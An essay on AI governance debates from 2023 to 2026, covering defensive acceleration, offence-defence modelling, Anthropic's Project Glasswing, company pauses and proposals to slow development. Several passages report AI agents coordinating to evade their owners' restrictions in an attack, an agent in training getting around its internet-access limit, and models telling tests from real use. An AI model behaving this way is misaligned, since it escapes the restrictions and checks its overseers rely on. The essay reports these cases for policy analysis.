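- Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasts, found little evidence that more funding makes a technology improve much faster. This weakens the case for an explosion once machines join the research effort.
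- The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that intelligence might run into a wall because problems become exponentially harder.

Bengio changed his mind in 2023 and became a leading advocate of caution. Hanson's point has held up fairly well so far, since several companies have advanced together. If many companies have similar systems, a takeover by one project is less likely, but that doesn't make any of the systems aligned, and it makes them harder to withhold.

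In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most complete case for treating AI as an ordinary tool, arguing that it is "normal technology". They compared it to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades, because people and organisations had to learn how to use them. They expected people to stay in control through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. They also thought that trying to keep AI in a few hands would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

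The attack on Hugging Face partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The agents exploited weaknesses that better security could have closed, and OpenAI could have recognized the need to monitor its message boards without a new theory of mind. But hundreds of normal tools do not coordinate to get around their owners' restrictions, so engineers would have to design those familiar controls to withstand the system itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's view also depends on AI spreading slowly enough for people to learn from mistakes. Such slow adoption is plausible in hospitals and courts, but a company can make a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon.

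### Who gets to call whom a child

Comparing people to children has often served those who wanted to rule them. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict an adult only to prevent harm to others, but he exempted societies "in which the race itself may be considered as in its nonage", or childhood. He probably believed this, but the exemption also justified the rule of the East India Company, which had governed much of India and employed him for 35 years.

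The parallel with AI companies is uncomfortable. Karpf agrees that a commercial race between them makes serious harm more likely, but says Amodei should not decide how fast they go. He notes that Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto reports that some readers took the call to slow down as marketing for the share sale. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the call as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. These suspicions do not refute the proposal, since it can be both sincere and self-serving, but they are good reasons not to let the companies write the rules alone.

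Even government rules may favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and safety tests more easily than small ones. Amodei says Anthropic tried to reduce this problem by supporting laws that exempt smaller developers. A reply in Lawfare to his essay urged legislators to show as much humility about AI as he did, because a definition based on today's systems may not fit future ones.

Part of the objection does not apply to Bostrom's version of the image. He wrote "we humans", which includes philosophers, officials and the heads of AI companies, and he said there was no adult. Amodei also includes AI companies in his list of groups that might misuse AI to seize power, after the Chinese government, democracies that are competitive in AI, and other undemocratic countries with large data centres. He suggests that the public watch AI companies carefully.

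Paternalism means restricting people for their own good, so not every restriction is paternalistic. A rule that stops a company from building something that might kill other people prevents harm to others, which Mill thought a legitimate reason to restrict even a mature adult. The charge of paternalism is strongest against rules that keep useful AI from ordinary people on the grounds that they might become dependent on it or believe foolish things, and weakest against limits on companies' most dangerous experiments.

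Unlike the child in the analogy, the public does not seem to be reaching for the gun. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. People may not understand the technology well, and they might change their minds if they saw what they were giving up. But if most of them would accept slower progress and a few companies are racing anyway, the public's immaturity is an odd reason to leave those companies in charge.

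## Giving defenders access first, limiting access and slowing down, 2023 to 2026

Most practical proposals from these years fell between giving a powerful technology to everyone and giving it to no one. Some people wanted to build defences first, and AI companies gave their most dangerous systems to selected defenders before releasing them to the public. By late 2026 the leading companies were also delaying some of their own work, though they still refused to stop.

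### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published an essay called *My techno-optimism* in November 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that it was a response to a manifesto by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wanted technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but feared that badly built superintelligence might kill people or permanently take away their power. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) called his alternative "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

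This adds a political condition to Bostrom's differential technological development. Buterin wanted defences that give nobody control over anyone else, whereas Bostrom had counted surveillance among the protective technologies. Buterin's examples included air filters, more secure software, and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in the air. Such defences largely avoid the question of who should act as the adult, because nobody has to judge who is mature enough to have them.

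Other technologies are harder to classify as defensive or offensive. Buterin hoped that devices connecting brains to computers might help people keep up with AI. Nielsen has heard some people call these devices obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive because a company or government might use them to influence their owners.

Defence is also hard to fund. Clean air in a school protects many people who never pay for it, so private companies will probably supply too little of it. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin about his essay, reported that the essay had inspired the startup incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a programme for defensive companies. That should help with products that customers want to buy, such as security software, but a pandemic defence that sits unused for twenty years needs a government or a donor to pay for it.

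By 2025 Buterin was also considering what to do if defences were not ready in time. According to Coinlive, he proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm, and using controls on industrial computer hardware to make a global "soft pause" possible. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their use every week. Each approval would cover every chip in the world, so nobody could switch off only a rival's. He thought a pause could cut the computing power available worldwide by 90% or more for a year or two, but he preferred to try liability first.

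The all-or-nothing rule is clever because it removes the most obvious way to abuse the switch. But manufacturers would have to build the mechanism into chips years before anyone needed it, and it would not cover the chips companies already own.

### When both sides have the same tool

Whether wider access makes people safer depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that countries are safest when defence has the advantage and they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI systems that find software flaws don't meet the second condition, because engineers and thieves want to find the same flaws.

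A defender can fix a flaw once and send the patch to every user, but an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that as both sides invest more, attackers may gain at first and defenders later.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and attackers and defenders have equally good tools, which find any given flaw with probability *x*. If they search independently, the chance that attackers find a particular flaw and defenders miss it is *x*(1 − *x*). The chance that attackers have at least one way in is then

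1 − [1 − *x*(1 − *x*)]<sup>20</sup>.

That is the risk if a user installs every patch immediately. A user who installs none is exposed to every flaw the attackers find, so their risk is 1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>20</sup>.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Risk with every patch | Risk with no patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 50% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | 85% | over 99% |
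| 99% | 18% | over 99% |

Very good tools eventually make the first user as safe as very bad tools did, but they never help the second user. So how fast people repair their systems matters as much as how fast they find flaws.

The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because two copies of the same tool tend to find the same flaws. A defender who searches first can therefore fix most of what an attacker would later find. This is the main argument for giving defenders access early.

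Defence is harder in biology because nobody can vaccinate eight billion people overnight. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the US government did not authorise it until December. Air filters and masks avoid this delay, which is a good reason for Buterin's interest in them.

### What defenders did with Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access first to organisations that maintain important software, about 50 of them by May, through Project Glasswing. It also committed $100 million in usage credits.

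The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, tested the model's ability to attack a simulated network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 in May. With so few attempts, luck could explain the difference. But a system that can sometimes carry out a long attack by itself is already dangerous, because an attacker can run it again if it fails.

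The main account of what defenders achieved is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May. After a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a new version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

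Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The model flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. If the rest are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

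Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects, and 75 had been patched. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. They were also dealing with a flood of worthless bug reports that other people had generated with AI. Companies fixed their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws with a model already on general sale.

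The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

He was right about the open-source repairs, at least in May, though many of the reports were recent. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but withholding them makes its claims hard to check. Mozilla's count suggests that Mythos was much better than the model Mozilla had used before, unless Mozilla's engineers also searched harder the second time. The count does not show that Mythos was better than every competitor.

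The update admits that the early period may be more dangerous than the time before it, because people now find flaws quickly but fix them slowly. Anthropic later shifted its support from finding flaws towards reporting them, fixing them and getting the patches to users. That seems right, because in the model above, finding flaws achieves nothing unless the patches are delivered.

### How long a restriction can last

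Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. Restrictions on a closed model therefore lose most of their value once an open-weight model can do the same things. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. The gap may be different for hacking.

The software industry usually waits 90 days before publishing a newly discovered flaw, so a four-month lead allows little more than one round of finding, reporting and fixing. If 75 patches represented one month's work and the pace never improved, maintainers would fix about 300 flaws in four months, or 8% of the estimated 3,900. The pace probably did improve as more of the 90-day periods ended, but maintainers would have had to work many times faster to fix most of the flaws.

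A short lead can still be useful if defenders start with the systems whose compromise would do the most damage. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and an attacker could have exploited it to create a convincing fake bank website. That flaw mattered much more than a thousand minor ones in programs that hardly anyone uses, and developers patched it.

OpenAI restricted particular abilities instead of a whole model. In September 2026 it began releasing a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests, and gave only a small group the full cyber capabilities. Most people can therefore benefit from the model before the security work is finished, but the filter has to distinguish a thief from an engineer testing her own company's network. Anthropic deals with this partly by checking security professionals and removing some of the safeguards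 for them, so access depends on what a person is qualified to do, as with a driving licence.

These arrangements also give a private company the role of the adult in the analogy, deciding who can be trusted with the technology. Anthropic's first partners were mostly large organisations, while a small hospital or a government Anthropic distrusted had to wait. This order was probably sensible, because protecting widely used software helps everyone who uses it. But Anthropic chose the order, and those who had to wait could not appeal.

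### Can AI help a novice in the laboratory?

In biology, companies limit access largely because they fear that AI could guide an unskilled person through making a dangerous virus. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested part of this fear in a randomised trial, published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic code. About half could use AI systems and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

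Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). The result is evidence that mid-2025 systems could not turn most beginners into competent virologists within weeks. It also supports the view that practical skill is a real barrier, as it was for Aum Shinrikyo.

However, the trial had only nine successes in total, so it provides little evidence about smaller effects. By a standard calculation, the results are compatible with AI nearly tripling the success rate or cutting it by about three quarters. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but that difference could also have been due to chance. The trial therefore neither confirms nor refutes Anthropic's claim that AI might already double or triple a person's chances of success in some relevant areas.

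The trial's other main limit is that it used systems from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with the newer ones. The trial also tested beginners over a fixed period, so it did not measure how much AI would help someone with a biology degree and a year to practise, or an attacker who could try again after failing.

Screening DNA orders is useful in any case. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #196* that the United States had a national policy for such screening by late November 2026. Its value will depend on whether companies follow it and whether attackers can order from abroad.

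### What followed the warning about mirror life

The December 2024 call for no one to create mirror bacteria went further. It has gained support so far. Many participants at a February 2025 meeting marking fifty years since Asilomar endorsed it, and later that year a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium.

Scientists still disagree about where to stop. Some would draw the line before a working mirror ribosome, which would make mirror proteins cheaply, because having one would remove a major obstacle to building a whole mirror cell. Others reply that a ribosome in a test tube is not alive and could produce useful drugs. A line close to the finished organism would block little useful research but leave less time to react if someone crossed it.

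This proposal was early as well as narrow. Sandberg describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can steer a technology most easily before it develops, but rarely know enough at that stage to want to. The biologists noticed the danger when almost nobody had money or a career invested in mirror cells. People who want to restrain AI, by contrast, have to do it after investors have committed large sums. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

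### The first pauses in AI

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy included a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The company then dropped this promise and said it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. Max More had made much the same objection to relinquishing nanotechnology.

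The argument is weaker if Anthropic makes its rivals move faster, and Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the company makes up for this by showing that careful practices are possible, which puts pressure on rivals to adopt them. For instance, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. This probably spreads some good habits, but nobody has measured whether that outweighs the effect of a faster race.

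In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the possibility that AI would soon automate AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means to slow down, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One signatory warned that the plan would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

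Preparing the means to slow down is sensible, since it would take time to build a system for verifying what companies do with their chips. It is also easy to support, because the signatories and their employers give up nothing until someone uses those means.

Amodei went further in September and proposed slowing down in three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

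- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check whether it keeps its promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

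Amodei thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent it on alignment. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, soon did the same. Elon Musk also backed Amodei. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public.

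OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face attack. In September, when an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access, the company paused again and stopped most work with its most capable models. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits people had set for it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company said the September pause had a "real competitive cost".

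These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without collapsing. But OpenAI alone decided when to end them, and by late November it had released a newer version, Astra 6.2.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI, though it may make refusing an audit more embarrassing for a company.

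### Six weeks, fourteen days and a ceiling on intelligence

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company would use the time mainly to protect its models against theft and improve their alignment. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

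A six-week delay is substantial when companies are only a few months apart, but small compared with how much the work has sped up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all progress stopped for six weeks of the year and continued at the doubled speed for the other 46, the company would still make as much progress as in 92 weeks at the earlier speed. It would make even more than that, because smaller experiments continued during the delay.

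Anthropic also stopped using each new leading model to research more capable ones during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait about 60 to 90 days. He compares the rule to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 120 days, and each generation does all the research for the next. A 14-day wait slows progress by about 10%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days slows it by 33% to 43%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. The effect would grow as AI did more of the research, which is when Amodei most wants to be able to slow down.

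He also proposed that companies assess a model's risks both before training it and before releasing it, and that government agencies or licensed auditors test leading models. A regulator would set ability thresholds that companies could not cross without adequate safeguards. He preferred this to a limit on computing power, presumably because better methods let companies do more with the same chips. But ability thresholds require tests that can detect a dangerous ability, and some models can already distinguish tests from ordinary use.

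OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, within hours. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might slip out of human control if it surpassed people by too much. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. This is close to the original "loaded guns" argument because it ties how much power people may have to how much they are ready for.

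OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words, and a lower figure is better. Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons difficult. Companies also improve their models a great deal after pretraining, so two models with similar perplexity may have very different abilities.

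UA.News points out that OpenAI did not explain what the government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without answers, the limit would restrain only companies that chose to obey it.

### Can outsiders check?

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the technology blog Tech Trenches, argues that nobody outside Anthropic can see its delay, because outsiders never saw the original schedule and will not see training begin. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus for investors, and it released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The blogger accepts that something in the schedule really did move, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

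Anthropic's shares rose nearly 16% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but they clearly didn't see it as a serious loss. If caution costs a company so little financially, the company could afford to be more cautious.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes outside evaluators, who were supposed to solve the problem of trust, but says companies have not given them the full access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that a legal duty to write risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade it. These are reasons to give evaluators legal powers. An evaluator who depends on a company's permission is in a weak position to report that the company has broken its word.

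### The case against slowing down

Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". But a country doesn't win by building a system it cannot control. If one country could gain permanent control over the others, falling behind would be a terrible risk, but the same prospect would give the others a strong reason to attack or to cut corners.

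Another objection is that the rules would mainly protect the companies that ask for them. In 2025 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get rules that suited it. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise it. The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI is public. That publicity is some reassurance about the present debate, but a regulator may operate for decades after the public has lost interest.

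Mowshowitz objects from the other side that Amodei has not shown Anthropic can build such systems safely. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The question is useful because it separates two beliefs Amodei holds, that a pause is impossible and that it would be bad.

Most opponents of a slowdown worry that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. Followers learn which methods work, train on the answers of released models and sometimes steal secrets. They would lose some of this help if the leaders slowed down.

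The article considers two ways to slow down. If American companies kept building new models but released them later, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or even grow. If American companies instead used less computing power for research, they would lose part of their lead but probably not all, because each further step in ability takes several times more computing power than the last. For example, if a company's effective computing power normally grows tenfold a year, halving it would set the company back by about 3.6 months.

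Such a loss would use up more than half of a six- or seven-month lead, so the United States could not repeat it often without an agreement or tighter chip controls. Nielsen notes that the Dutch company ASML has an effective monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, and that a competitor might need well over a decade to match them. Chip controls may therefore last much longer than a four-month lead in software. But the estimates of China's position are uncertain, and a Chinese breakthrough in method could quickly make them wrong.

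The choice between the two ways of slowing down also depends on which danger people want to reduce. Delaying releases gives defenders time to fix their software and keeps new abilities from criminals for longer. It does much less to reduce the risk of accidents inside the companies, where agents can work on the next generation of models for months before the public sees them.
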